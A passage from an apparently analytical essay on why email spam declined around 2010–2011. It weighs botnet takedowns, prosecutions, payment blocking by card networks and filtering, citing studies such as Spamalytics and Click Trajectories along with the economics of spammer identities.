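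Other botnets recovered after being disrupted. Defenders closed control servers of Cutwail in August 2010, and disrupted Kelihos in September 2011 and a new variant of it in April 2012. Cutwail and Kelihos were still among the largest spam botnets in 2014, when Pagani and colleagues tested them against greylisting. Mariposa's attackers regained control of the botnet and used it to attack internet providers.

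Cleaning infected computers makes a botnet harder to revive because its operator has fewer machines to recover. In the first week after the Rustock takedown, about 1.7 million IP addresses tried to connect to its servers. Microsoft could see these addresses and worked with internet providers to warn the computers' owners. Some months later, it estimated that Rustock had shrunk to less than half its size, according to eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown*. Waledac fell from at least 70,000 infected addresses to about 22,000 in a year, though some of that decline would have happened anyway as people replaced their computers.

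Alex Lanstein of FireEye argued that only arrests make a takedown last. His example was Mega-D, which FireEye had disrupted by working with domain registrars. The FBI arrested its alleged author in 2010, and Sophos' *Spambot evolution* reports no new infections after that. But an arrest isn't always necessary. Nobody appeared in court to answer for Rustock, and Grum shut down while its operator was still free. Lanstein's argument is stronger for stopping spammers than for stopping a particular botnet, since an operator who stays free can start another one.

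Operators also redesigned their botnets. In July 2011, Krebs on Security reported on TDL-4, malware that had infected 4.5 million computers. Its operators could pass instructions from one infected machine to another, so defenders could not disable it by shutting down a few servers. Ife and colleagues later used download records from 12 million computers to follow three malware operations that police had targeted in late 2015. The operators moved their activity elsewhere or continued despite the police action.

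Takedowns in a related market have had similarly short-lived effects. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined two waves of takedowns of websites that, for a fee, attack other sites by flooding them with traffic. The two biggest services, which accounted for over half of the attacks such services reported, survived both waves. New small services replaced those that had closed, and the market changed little in the long run.

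### Prosecutions and the CAN-SPAM Act

The main American law on spam is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which took effect on 1 January 2004. It allows unsolicited advertising as long as senders are truthful and stop writing to people who ask them to. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and internet providers can bring cases under it, and the usual penalty is a fine.

The FTC judged the CAN-SPAM Act useful because it had made dozens of actions against alleged spammers possible, according to ASIS International's *Has Spam Been Canned?* (2006). But the number of actions measures enforcement, not the amount of spam. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* reports that the security company MX Logic found that compliance never exceeded 7% of spam and later stayed below 1%. In his thesis, *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (2010), Kigerl found that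 the law had no observable effect on the amount of spam, and that compliance with one of the three rules he tested had fallen.

Kigerl later reached a more favourable view in *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (2015), which compared 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 with monthly news reports of enforcement. Months with more trials or convictions were followed by months with less spam. Fines made no difference, perhaps because many spammers could afford them. More days in detention were associated with less spam, but more news articles about detentions were associated with more spam. Kigerl suggested that short detentions made the punishment look trivial, and recommended longer prison sentences.

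His data fit that explanation but don't establish it. News about detentions may accompany more spam because the police are busier when spam is high. Trials may accompany less spam because botnet takedowns and better filters came at around the same time. The data also can't show what long sentences would do if American courts imposed them more often, since spammers can work from countries where those courts have no power. When control servers for Cutwail closed in 2010, the United States fell from first or second to eighteenth among sources of spam, and spam from Europe and Latin America rose.

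## Spam revenue and the blocking of card payments

Spammers in Russia could ignore American courts, but their Western customers paid by Visa or Mastercard, so the spammers needed a bank that would accept the payments. Researchers in California measured how much one botnet's spam earned, then looked for the part of the business that would be hardest for spammers to replace.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million messages

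Because spammers don't publish accounts, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) investigated spam revenue in *Spamalytics* by making part of the spam from a working botnet called Storm lead to their own websites. Storm's operators ran a few master servers, but the infected computers that sent the spam could reach those servers only through other infected computers, called proxies. The researchers deliberately infected eight of their own machines, which became proxies, and rewrote the orders that passed through them.

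1. A bot asked one of these proxies for work. The master server sent back a message template, a list of addresses and a list of links to insert.
2. The researchers' software replaced the links with links to harmless copies of the advertised sites. It also added the researchers' own test accounts to the address list.
3. The bot composed a different message for each address and sent it.
4. The bot reported which deliveries had succeeded. The software removed the test accounts from the report so that Storm's operators would not notice them.

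Kanich and colleagues argued that this caused no extra spam, because the bots would otherwise have sent the same messages through other proxies.

Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the bots sent a pharmacy advertisement to about 348 million addresses. Receiving servers accepted roughly 83 million of the messages. The copied pharmacy site had 10,522 visitors, and 28 of them tried to buy something. The site showed an error when they clicked "Checkout", so nobody paid, but the researchers counted each click as a sale. The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. The campaign produced about one sale for every 12 million messages sent, although with so few sales, chance alone could have made the total 20 or 40.

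The test accounts showed how much of the spam got past the major filters. The table also covers two campaigns that spread Storm itself by offering software for viewing an electronic postcard.

| Filter | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 68 | 18 | 23 |
| Yahoo | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Hotmail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Barracuda appliance | 1,310 | not tested | 83 |

*Messages that reached the inbox, per million sent to the test accounts*

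Gmail stopped more than 99.99% of the pharmacy spam, but Storm's spam was probably easy to block. Of the bots that reported deliveries, 81% appeared on the Composite Blocking List, and most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any instructions. Half of the other listed bots were added within an hour and a half. Hotmail refused most of the messages, while Gmail accepted many and filed them as junk. Kanich and colleagues warned against ranking the providers on one botnet's spam over a few weeks. They had also set their department's Barracuda appliance to be slightly more permissive than usual.

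### Revenue and cost

The pharmacy campaign earned about $7.86 per million messages. Spammers for hire reportedly charged just under $80 per million, so a customer paying that price would have lost about 90% of the money, and more after the pharmacy took its share. Kanich and colleagues suggested that Storm's operators sent the pharmacy spam for their own profit and paid only for programmers. The pharmacy and postcard campaigns had almost identical mixes of target addresses, which supports this.

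Kanich and colleagues controlled about 1.5% of Storm's bots. They estimated that the campaign would have brought in roughly $3.5 million over a year if run across the whole botnet. One press report had credited Storm's spam with "millions and millions of dollars every day". The researchers called their extrapolation dangerous because the sample was small, but thought the profit might be low enough for new defences to eliminate it.

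In 2012 the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated that spam brought in about $200 million a year and cost everybody else about $20 billion, a hundred times as much. Their list of costs, quoted in the New Statesman, includes the time people spend on unwanted mail, wanted messages missed in the junk folder, filtering services, and servers with more than five times the capacity that mail would otherwise need.

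Both estimates are rough. The published article gives the $20 billion as a worldwide cost, while an earlier version gave it as the cost for the United States alone. The revenue figure depends on outsiders' inferences about the spam business. *Show Me the Money*, by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, described what was known about the number and size of orders as "poor at best". But even if the true cost were a tenth of the estimate, it would still be ten times the revenue.

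### Affiliate programmes

Around 2000, a spammer might have run the whole business himself, from sending the mail to shipping the goods. By 2010 most worked as affiliates, according to *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011). An affiliate programme ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. The spammer brought in customers and received a commission of 30 to 50% of what they spent. The programme usually paid this commission through an online payment service such as WebMoney.

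One of the researchers' purchases shows how many companies a sale could involve. On 27 October 2010 the Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. Its link led to a domain registered nine days earlier with a Russian registrar. A machine in China answered lookups for the domain, and another in Brazil served the shop, which belonged to Mailien, a Russian affiliate programme. The payment page came from a server in Turkey, and the money went to Azerigazbank, a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later a package arrived from Chennai, India.

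SpamIt, an affiliate programme for pharmacy spam, closed in autumn 2010. Its spammers lost that income but could apply to other programmes. Levchenko and colleagues identified 30 programmes that sold pharmaceuticals through spam between August and October 2010. GlavMed, SpamIt's sister programme, was still taking card payments in 2011. Payment blocking is unlikely to have closed SpamIt, because Visa did not tighten its rules for online pharmacies until June 2011.

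### Tracing spam to the banks

To find out which services the programmes shared, Levchenko and colleagues collected 969 million links from spam sent between 1 August and 31 October 2010. Software visited the domains behind 98% of them and grouped shops whose pages had similar code. The researchers then matched the groups to programmes. About 38% of the links led to shops selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software, and these shops belonged to 45 programmes or brands.

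The researchers still had to find out who received the money. When a customer pays by card, the shop passes the card number to its own bank, the acquiring bank. That bank asks the customer's bank for approval through Visa's or Mastercard's network and later collects the money. The researchers attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. The shops' banks obtained approval for 76 and collected the money for 56. The company that issued the cards could see which acquiring bank had handled each transaction.

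Thirteen banks had handled all 76 purchases. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. The percentage measures advertising, not sales, and the study left out pornography and gambling. The estimate also assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which was true in the test purchases with two exceptions.

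### Why banks were harder to replace

Domain registrations and web hosting were also concentrated in a few companies, but a spammer who lost one of these could quickly buy another.

| Service | Largest provider's share | Alternatives | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | almost 40% | about 900 accredited registrars, besides others | under $1 a domain in bulk |
| Web hosting | just over 10% | thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | from about $30 a month |
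| Card payments | over 60% | few banks willing to serve these shops | days or weeks of checks, plus setup fees |

Banks were cautious because an acquiring bank is liable when a customer disputes a charge and the shop has disappeared. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a later study by some of the same researchers, reports that banks and payment companies commonly withheld 10% of a risky shop's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A programme that lost its account could also lose this money, sometimes hundreds of thousands of dollars. Other payment methods were no real substitute, because card networks had supplied more than 95% of the revenue of one large online pharmacy.

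Levchenko and colleagues kept buying spam-advertised goods for four months after their main study. Many affiliate programmes changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared, so the programmes seemed to have few banks to choose from.

"Click Trajectories" proposed that American banks refuse card payments for the kinds of goods spammers sold when the money would go to an acquiring bank the paper had identified. Defenders could find a programme's new bank with a few test purchases, probably faster than the programme could open another account, whereas a spammer on an IP blacklist can usually move before the defender reacts. The proposal would have been practical at first because most programmes labelled their sales honestly. In the study, 85% of the pharmacy purchases carried the code for drug stores, possibly because Visa fined banks heavily for false codes. But a programme under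 pressure could hide its sales behind a shell company in another line of business.

### Complaints against merchant accounts

In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines, and required banks that signed up new high-risk online shops to have at least $100 million in capital. Brand owners could buy a suspected counterfeit and send the evidence to the card network, which found the seller's acquiring bank and told it to act or face fines.

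McCoy and colleagues tested how well this worked. Over two years they tried to buy from 40 programmes, 25 selling pharmaceuticals and 15 selling software, and they also had details of about 170 complaints by brand owners. Software sellers were hit hardest. Most of them had processed payments through the same four banks until late November 2011, when a large software company began a series of complaints against their accounts. Three of those banks stopped appearing in the researchers' purchases, and the programmes moved to eleven others. Many programmes also began to refuse orders. At one, The Software Sellers, only one of 25 attempted purchases went through. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the campaign had decimated card sales of counterfeit software.

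Pharmacy programmes coped better. Some closed, and others turned to riskier ways of taking payments or completed fewer orders, but many kept finding banks. After a Latvian bank closed nearly all its accounts for such merchants in February 2011, pharmacies turned to banks in Mauritius and Georgia, and later in China. One programme, 33Drugs, used accounts at several banks so it could keep selling if it lost one. McCoy and colleagues attributed the complaints' weaker effect on pharmacies to less careful execution.

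These results probably overstate the effect of the complaints. A Baltic banking crisis affected one of the software sellers' four banks around the same time. Some programmes had also learned to recognise test purchases, so they may have refused the researchers while still serving real customers. The test purchases were also irregular, with few between April and August 2011.

The study measured whether shops could take card payments, not how much email spam they paid for. Many programmes also attracted customers through search results, so email spam may not have fallen as much as sales. Google (2015) listed the disruption of payments for spam-advertised pharmacies and counterfeit software among its academic partners' successes, but it was not a neutral judge because it had supported the *Click Trajectories* research.

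### Fraud without a card merchant

Payment blocking works when the spammer's customers pay a shop by card, but much fraud makes money in other ways. A stock spammer, for example, buys shares in an obscure company, sends emails praising it, and sells when the price rises. The victims buy shares through ordinary brokers, so the spammer never needs to take a card payment.

Spam that spreads malware doesn't depend on card payments, and neither does phishing. In the Storm study, Kanich and colleagues recorded one infection for about every 265,000 postcard messages, a response rate nearly fifty times that of the pharmacy campaign. They estimated that Storm's postcard campaigns could recruit between 3,500 and 8,500 new bots a day.

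In other frauds, the victim sends the money directly. An employee deceived by a false invoice makes an ordinary bank transfer, and someone who believes a friend is stranded abroad may wire cash. Visa's rules for merchants don't apply to either payment, and no brand owner has a reason to make test purchases. A bank can still close the account that received the money, but the fraudster usually has the money by then.

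## How much of the decline each measure explains

A filter can keep spam out of inboxes even if spammers send as much as ever, whereas a bank that closed a pill shop's account could reduce spam only by making it less profitable to send. Estimating how much each measure contributed therefore means asking separately what kept spam out of inboxes and why spammers sent less of it. Some of the best evidence on the first question comes from a British internet provider in the weeks around McColo's disconnection.

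### One provider's filters, stage by stage

Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined mail sent between 6 October and 24 November 2008 to a provider whose roughly 150,000 customers were individuals and small and medium-sized businesses. On most weekdays they received 1.1 to 1.6 million wanted messages, and that number stayed fairly steady throughout.

The provider checked mail in stages. It could refuse a message if the connecting address was on the Policy Block List, the sender failed greylisting, or the sending machine made SMTP errors. For a few customers, it also refused mail from blacklisted addresses and mail to addresses that did not exist. The rules varied by customer domain. Mail that passed these checks went to a content filter supplied by Cloudmark.

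Before McColo lost its connection, the early checks stopped between 32% and 56% of the spam, depending on the day. Afterwards they stopped a steadier 43% or so. Cloudmark's filter therefore caught about half of the detected spam in both periods, much more than one would expect from the sender-control explanation. But the filter matched fingerprints of spam that users had reported, so its share is weak evidence of how well a program can judge new wording.

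McColo's disconnection changed how much mail individual rules blocked far more than it changed the overall split. The provider had refused 900,000 messages to non-existent addresses on some days before the disconnection, but refused about 50,000 a day afterwards. Mail from blacklisted addresses also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. In slides on the study, Clayton asked whether the lost spam had been hard to block, since losing easily blocked spam would matter little. Much of it was easy to block at this provider, so a provider that relied on blacklists would have noticed less improvement than one that relied on content filtering.

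Spamhaus drew the same conclusion. It recommended connection filtering to anyone whose delivered spam fell by more than 30% after the McColo shutdown, because they had evidently been accepting botnet mail that a blacklist would have blocked. Spamhaus supplies such blacklists, but its reasoning is sound.

### Why other companies report 90% or more

Other companies credit the connection stage with far more than 43%. Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report* for the first half of 2011 covers a filtering service for thousands of business customers. Each month from July 2010 to June 2011, the service's outer servers blocked between 85 and 95% of incoming messages, using sender reputation and other rules that ignored content. The other 5 to 15% went on to the content filter and included nearly all the wanted mail, so the outer servers must have blocked an even higher share of the spam.

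Abusix's *The Role of ESPs in Blocking Spam* claims that checking IP addresses against the company's blacklist blocks more than 99% of all spam when the sending server connects. Abusix sells the blacklist and gives no data or method for the figure.

The 43% and 99% figures could both be right. Clayton's provider used blacklists for only a few customers, so its early checks stopped less spam than they could have. The other companies also had different customers, and spam changed between 2008 and 2011.

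The share of unwanted mail stopped at the connection stage also depends on how many messages each dropped connection would have carried. The Messaging Anti-Abuse Working Group (MAAWG), a trade association of internet providers and mail companies, collected figures from members who ran 127 million mailboxes. MAAWG's *Email Metrics Program* (2006) reports that in the last quarter of 2005 these members dropped 61.3 billion connections and blocked or marked 142.5 billion messages. The connection stage therefore stopped 30% of the unwanted mail if each dropped connection would have carried one message, and 81% if each would have carried ten. Nobody can know the right number, because the server disconnects before the sender says how many messages or recipients there are. Some networks also discard an address's traffic before any connection exists, which MAAWG's members could not count.

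### The same two filters in a different order

Even a perfect count would not separate the effects of overlapping filters, because it would attribute every message that both would have caught to the one that acts first.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 spam messages arrive. A blacklist would catch 800 of them and a content filter 900. Both would catch 750, so only the blacklist would catch 50, only the content filter would catch 150, and neither would catch the remaining 50.

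| Order | Blacklist stops | Content filter stops | Messages that reach the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklist first | 800 (84%) | 150 (16%) | 50 |
| Content filter first | 50 (5%) | 900 (95%) | 50 |

*Percentages are shares of the 950 messages stopped*

The blacklist's share is 84% if it runs before the content filter and 5% if it runs after, though Alice's inbox is the same either way. Providers nearly always run the blacklist first because a lookup takes so little computing. Clayton's slides describe filters as "an expensive way to block spam". Published shares therefore favour the connection stage because it runs first, regardless of how much spam would arrive without it.

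Removing one filter at a time gives a different answer. Without the blacklist, 100 messages reach the inbox, and without the content filter, 200 do. In this example the content filter does more to protect the inbox, even though it stops only 16% of the spam when it runs after the blacklist. Clayton's data can't show whether the same was true of his provider, because Cloudmark's filter never received the messages that the earlier checks refused.

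### Botnet spam was the easiest to filter

Most of the messages refused at the connection came from botnets. Hearn wrote that botnets send enormous volumes of spam but that it is "the easiest spam to filter", and he spent very little of his time on Gmail's abuse team thinking about them. The Policy Block List already covered the home connections that bots used.

A provider's percentages therefore depend heavily on how active the botnets are. Suppose a provider receives 900 botnet messages, which it refuses at the connection, and 100 other spam messages, which its content filter has to judge. The connection stage stops 90% of the spam. If half the botnet mail disappears, that share falls to 82%, although the blacklist works as well as before and the content filter still has 100 messages to judge. The percentage that Microsoft's outer servers blocked began to decline in January 2011, and Microsoft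 attributed this to the inactivity of the Rustock botnet.

An anti-spam worker made a similar calculation in the comments on CircleID's *Spam continues to drop* (2011). He estimated that botnets' share of all spam had fallen from about 95% to about 80%. If other spam had stayed constant at 5 of every original 100 messages, botnet spam would have fallen from 95 to 20 and total spam from 100 to 25. He also estimated that internet providers blocked more than 98 or 99% of botnet spam. If he was right, only about one or two of the 75 messages no longer sent would have got past the providers.

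The decline in volume made little difference to people whose providers already filtered well. It mattered more to the providers, which needed fewer servers, and to people with poor filters.

### The fall in volume after 2010

The best-known series on spam volume comes from Symantec's MessageLabs service. Krebs on Security plotted it from 2007 to 2012, and it fell from highs of 6 trillion spam messages a month to just below 1 trillion, or from about 200 billion a day to about 33 billion.

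Symantec's announcements cover the steepest part of the decline. History of Information quotes a company post from June 2011. IT Business Edge's *June 2011 Spam and Phishing Report* and Dark Reading's *Spam now accounts for 78.6 percent of all email traffic* and *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* give further dates.

| Date | Spam messages a day (billion) | Event |
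|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | 121.5 | |
| July 2010 | 230 | Symantec's peak |
| End of September 2010 | 100 | SpamIt closes |
| Mid-November 2010 | 75 | |
| Just before 25 December 2010 | 80.2 | Rustock and two other botnets pause |
| About 1 January 2011 | 33.5 | |
| Week before 16 March 2011 | 52 | Microsoft seizes Rustock's servers |
| Days after the seizure | 33 | |
| June 2011 | 39.2 | |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Either spam nearly doubled within a month, or Symantec calculated the two figures differently. The July figure fits better with the 6 trillion a month in the longer series. The share of the decline attributed to later events depends heavily on which figure is used as the starting point.

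| Period | Share of the fall, starting from June 2010 | Share of the fall, starting from July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Before SpamIt closed | 26% | 68% |
| End of September to mid-November | 30% | 13% |
| Mid-November to the week before Rustock's seizure | 28% | 12% |
| Rustock's seizure to June 2011 | 16% | 7% |

These shares say when spam fell, and nothing about why. Still, they limit what any one event can explain.

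### Which causes fit the dates

Krebs wrote that SpamIt's closure marked the start of a steep and steady decline. Symantec's figures show that spam fell by a quarter in about six weeks after the closure. Cyren, a security company formerly called Commtouch, measured a drop of 18% between September and October and about 30% by December. The Bredolab takedown happened in the same weeks, and Dark Reading's *Spam Down In October* (2010) reports that Symantec also credited the break-up of several gangs that used the Zeus malware. SpamIt's closure can therefore explain a short-run fall of roughly a fifth to a quarter at most.

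The takedown of the Rustock botnet can't explain the start of the decline. Terry Zink, who worked on spam filtering at Microsoft, wrote on Microsoft's blog in 2012 that spam had peaked in May 2010 and fallen ever since. He thought the takedown had sped up the decline but was not solely responsible for it. A CircleID article includes his earlier estimate that the decline began around April 2010, before the Bredolab, Rustock and Coreflood takedowns. He had charted a drop of over 75% from mid-2010 to August 2011. Microsoft's customer base was growing during that time, so the fall per customer was even larger.

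Other data support Zink on the order of events. Google's *Q3’10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) found 16% less spam between July and September than in the previous quarter, and SpamIt closed only at the end of that period. Symantec acknowledged in its post that spam "had been dropping before this event". Zink's argument is weaker against takedowns in general, since defenders disrupted Mariposa in March 2010, before the peak, and Cutwail in August. Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report* credits the Cutwail and Rustock takedowns as the primary reason the number of messages its service blocked fell from 89.2 billion in July 2010 to 21.9 billion in May 2011. But the Cutwail takedown came after Zink's turning point, and Cutwail recovered.

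Of all the measures, the seizure of Rustock's servers had the clearest effect on a particular date. Symantec saw spam drop by 33.6% between 15 and 17 March 2011, which is too fast for a gradual cause. By May the total had climbed back to 41.7 billion a day, leaving a lasting reduction of about 13 billion a day, a quarter of the level just before the seizure.

Even this understates how closely SpamIt and Rustock were linked. According to Krebs on Security (2011), data from the security company M86 show that Rustock's output collapsed after SpamIt closed. If Rustock's operators had lost their paying customers, the seizure removed a botnet that was already sending less. As with the two filters, the overlap is attributed to whichever event came first. Symantec's figures conflict with M86's on the timing, though, because Symantec still attributed 47.5% of all spam to Rustock at the end of 2010.

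Data on the goods advertised can't separate the effects of SpamIt's closure and Rustock's seizure either. Pharmacy advertisements made up 64.2% of spam at the end of 2010 and 40% in June 2011. These percentages and Symantec's totals for late December and June imply that pharmacy spam fell from about 51 billion messages a day to 16 billion, while all other spam fell only from 29 billion to 24 billion. SpamIt paid for pharmacy spam and Rustock sent it, so the closure and the seizure would each have reduced pharmacy spam more than other spam.

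Better filtering fits the early start of the decline. Hearn wrote that by around mid-2010 Gmail had put enough pressure on spammers to make their older techniques unprofitable. The commenter on CircleID also thought that improved blocking had cut the return on running a botnet. This is plausible because a small improvement to an already good filter can greatly reduce a spammer's income. If a filter goes from catching 98% of spam to catching 99%, half as much gets through and the spammer earns half as much. But nobody published monthly industry-wide figures on how much spam the filters caught, so this explanation rests on engineers' recollections and the timing of the decline.

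Card controls came too late to cause most of the fall. When Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, Symantec's spam count was already down to 39.2 billion a day. It later fell to about 33 billion, so the drop after June 2011 was only 3 to 7% of the total decline, depending on the starting point. Card controls may have done more to stop spam from returning, but data on the decline can't show whether they did.

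Some spammers may have moved to other work. Symantec noted a rise in attacks that flood websites with traffic, another use for botnets, and Martin (2011), in *Spam levels take a nose dive*, repeated the suggestion that botnet owners were looking for other income. Zink thought that spammers had followed people to social networks and mobile phones. Spammers could still send large volumes of email. In August 2011, according to the CircleID commenter, the Festi botnet reversed most of the previous eighteen months' decline within a few days.

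### A comparison between countries

The Japanese provider IIJ had something closer to a control group, because Japanese access providers had widely blocked port 25 and few home computers in Japan could send botnet spam. IIJ's *Messaging Technology* (2011) compared the spam the company received in the first thirteen weeks of 2011 with the same weeks of 2010. Spam from the United States, India and Brazil had fallen to less than half its earlier volume, while spam from Japan was still at about 80%.

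This is good evidence that the missing spam came mainly from botnets. IIJ attributed the difference to Rustock, which is harder to establish. Microsoft seized the botnet only in the eleventh of the thirteen weeks, and the comparison with 2010 also includes the effects of SpamIt's closure. Spam from China and Russia had held up at about 80%. IIJ suggested that Japanese spammers worked from China by other methods and that Russia had a different botnet. Both are reasonable, but IIJ offered them after seeing the result.

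### Counts that did not fall

The mail operators' own figures show no comparable decline. MAAWG's *Email Metrics Program* (2011), which covers more than 500 million mailboxes, reports 3,508 dropped connections and blocked or marked messages per mailbox in the second quarter of 2010, 3,761 in the third and 3,016 in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure was higher than a year earlier. M3AAWG (2014), published after the association changed its name, reports 5,577 per mailbox in early 2012 and 9,099 in the second quarter of 2014. Unwanted mail stayed between 87 and 90% of the total.

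One possible reason is that the two data sets cover different people. Zink's and Google's figures came largely from business customers, while MAAWG's members included large consumer providers. Neil Schwartzman, who ran an anti-spam campaign group, objected to Zink's article on these grounds, since many spammers aimed only at Yahoo, Hotmail, Gmail and AOL. Zink replied that Cisco and Symantec also saw a decline, but conceded that consumer providers might be seeing something different.

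The operators' series also has faults. Wanted mail per mailbox rose from 403 messages in the last quarter of 2010 to 782 in the first quarter of 2012. The mail people received probably did not nearly double in fifteen months. A change in which companies took part is a better explanation, and it would also affect the count of unwanted mail. MAAWG's *Email Metrics Report 12* also shows blocked items per mailbox rising from 3,816 to 4,553 in the quarter when McColo went offline, while nearly all other sources recorded a collapse. A quarterly average could hide a mid-quarter collapse, but a series that does not reflect the McColo shutdown is weak evidence that nothing happened in 2010.

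The fall in botnet spam is well supported, because several companies observed it and the sharpest drops match known events. How far it fell across email worldwide is much less certain.

### What a percentage split would need

To measure how much spam each filter stops, a provider would have to accept a random sample of all connections, including those it would normally refuse. It would run every filter on every message in the sample without blocking any, and people would label each message as spam or not. The provider could then calculate how much the filters overlap and what share of the spam each one would catch, for any order of applying them.

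That would still measure only the immediate loss from removing a filter, because spammers would change their methods once they noticed that a control was gone. A provider could leave a control off for a small group of mailboxes for months, but spammers adapt to what works on most mailboxes, so they might not react to the test. Switching it off for everybody would show the full effect, but no provider is likely to accept the consequences.

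To explain the fall in the volume sent, researchers would need a monthly count of each botnet's delivery attempts from about 2009 to 2013, made by one method and including attempts that receivers refused. They would also need the share of each botnet's mail that reached inboxes and records of what the affiliate programmes paid their spammers. They could then see whether a spammer's income fell before his volume did, as the filtering explanation predicts, or whether his volume fell first because he had lost his bots.

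Even complete records might not show what percentage of the decline each measure caused. Suppose a spammer earns $8 per million messages and spends $3 to send them. If better filters cut his income to $4, he still makes a profit and continues. If a takedown instead raises his costs to $6, he also continues. If both happen, he loses $2 per million messages and stops, though neither measure alone would have reduced his spam.

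## Why sender identities were harder to change than message text

A spammer who earned a few dollars per million messages could afford only cheap ways around a filter, such as rewording the message. Replacing an IP address, a domain or an account took money or time, and the replacement lost most of its value once receivers had marked it as a source of spam.

Ramachandran and Feamster argued in 2006 that spammers could change their text at negligible cost, both for each recipient and whenever users updated their filters, but had much less freedom to change their internet provider, IP address range or botnet. Hearn thought shared blacklists worked better than phrase rules for the same reason, since each listing destroyed something the spammer had paid for.

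The Storm botnet's operators had ways around both content filters and blacklists, but getting around blacklists took far more work. According to Kanich and colleagues, content filters forced spammers to write software that varies every message. Storm's templates used a small macro language that inserted words from lists, random identifiers and dates. Once someone had written that software, it could produce more variants with no extra work. Blacklists forced spammers to send through other people's computers, which led to large botnets that constantly needed new machines. About a quarter of the 470 million messages in the three Storm campaigns that Kanich and colleagues studied were sent only to infect more machines.

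They also compared the share of a bot's mail that receiving servers accepted before and after the bot appeared on the Composite Blocking List. The share fell after the listing at most of the 10,879 domains they examined. They couldn't be sure the listing caused the drop, because receivers might also have learned to recognise the messages.

### When an identity pays for itself

An identity is worth buying if

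N × r > p + N × c

where N is the number of messages the spammer sends under it before receivers block it, r is the revenue per message, p is the price of the identity, and c is the cost of sending one message. The spammer therefore needs N to be larger than p / (r − c). For a new wording p is almost zero, so it pays even if a filter catches it after a handful of messages.

Unlike new message text, a new email account had a market price. In January 2013, Krebs on Security listed prices of about 30 cents for a Gmail account and 3.5 cents for a Yahoo account. Storm's pharmacy campaign earned $7.86 per million messages sent. At that rate, if sending cost nothing, the Gmail account would have to send about 38,000 messages to earn back its price, and the Yahoo account about 4,500.

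The result depends heavily on which messages one counts.

| Basis | Revenue per million | Gmail account (30 cents) | Yahoo account (3.5 cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | $7.86 | 38,200 | 4,450 |
| Messages sent, if the spammer keeps half the revenue | $3.93 | 76,300 | 8,900 |
| Messages accepted by receiving servers | $33.03 | 9,100 | 1,060 |
| Messages in inboxes, if one accepted message in 50 got there (invented) | $1,652 | 180 | 21 |

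*Messages needed to earn back the price of one account*

The last row is there because nobody knows how many of Storm's messages reached inboxes. Spammers bought webmail accounts because mail from a large provider was more likely to arrive, so the first row probably overstates how much mail an account had to send. Kanich and colleagues strongly caution against using their sales rates to justify assumptions about other campaigns. The sales are from 2008 and the account prices are from 2013, and the calculation assumes that people respond to mail from a webmail account as they did to Storm's messages.

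It is reasonable to assume that sending is free for operators with their own botnet, but not for customers who hired one. Those customers paid almost $80 per million messages, which makes c larger than r, so they lost money even if their sender identities were free. The snowshoe seller wanted about $33 per million messages for rented addresses. At that price, a customer with Storm's response rate would at best have broken even if receiving servers had accepted every message.

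Despite all these doubts, the Gmail account has to send about 8.6 times as many messages as the Yahoo account in every row, because the revenue per message cancels out of the ratio. A provider can thus drive spammers away by charging more for accounts, closing them sooner, or both.

The time until the block matters because N is the sending rate multiplied by that time. A spammer who needs 38,000 messages from an account and has ninety minutes must send about 420 a minute. If the provider blocks the account in three minutes, he must send about 12,700 a minute. This is why speed was so important to Hearn. It also agrees with an earlier economic model by Goodman and Rounthwaite which, according to Kanich and colleagues, shows that a spammer does best by sending as fast as possible.

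Goodman and Rounthwaite observed in *Stopping Outgoing Spam* that a sending provider could stop spam by charging for every message, but that this would annoy people. They noted that the provider only has to make the average cost over an account's lifetime exceed the spammer's profit, so it can challenge an account occasionally, for example with another CAPTCHA. At $2 per thousand answers, a common price in 2010, one CAPTCHA cost as much as Storm earned from about 250 messages sent, or from 60 accepted. Somebody who sends 20 messages a day would see a CAPTCHA every twelve days if the provider required one per 250 messages, and every three days if it required one per 60.

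### Changing several features at once

The calculation so far treats each account separately. But Gmail lets bad scores spread between the features of a message, so a spammer can lose all his identities when receivers recognise any part of the campaign.

Suppose a spammer sends a campaign from 100 accounts that cost 30 cents each, with links to one domain that cost a dollar. The spammer has $31 at stake.

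| What receivers recognise | Loss if scores stay separate | Loss if scores spread |
|---|---|---|
| One account | $0.30 | $31 |
| The link | $1 | $31 |
| The message template | nothing | $31 |

Suppose receivers flag the link after a million messages, when the campaign has earned $7.86 at Storm's rate. If receivers score the link and the accounts separately, the spammer keeps his accounts, buys a new domain for $1 and has $6.86 left. If the link's bad score spreads to the accounts, he has to replace everything for $31, and the campaign has lost $23.14.

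The template row matters for the dispute between sender controls and content classifiers because message text, though easy to change, can still help a filter find sender identities that are harder to replace. A spammer who forgets to reword an old message may expose a hundred new accounts.

A spammer who tries to change every feature a filter scores can also make mistakes. If he replaces each feature correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, he gets all of them right in 81% of campaigns when the filter scores four features, 36% when it scores twenty and 8% when it scores fifty. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, but the chance of making at least one still grows with the number of features.

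Filters can force spammers to change only the features that honest senders don't share. Spammers can safely keep using shared features, such as a large webmail provider's servers or a phrase common in newsletters.

### Who makes identities scarce

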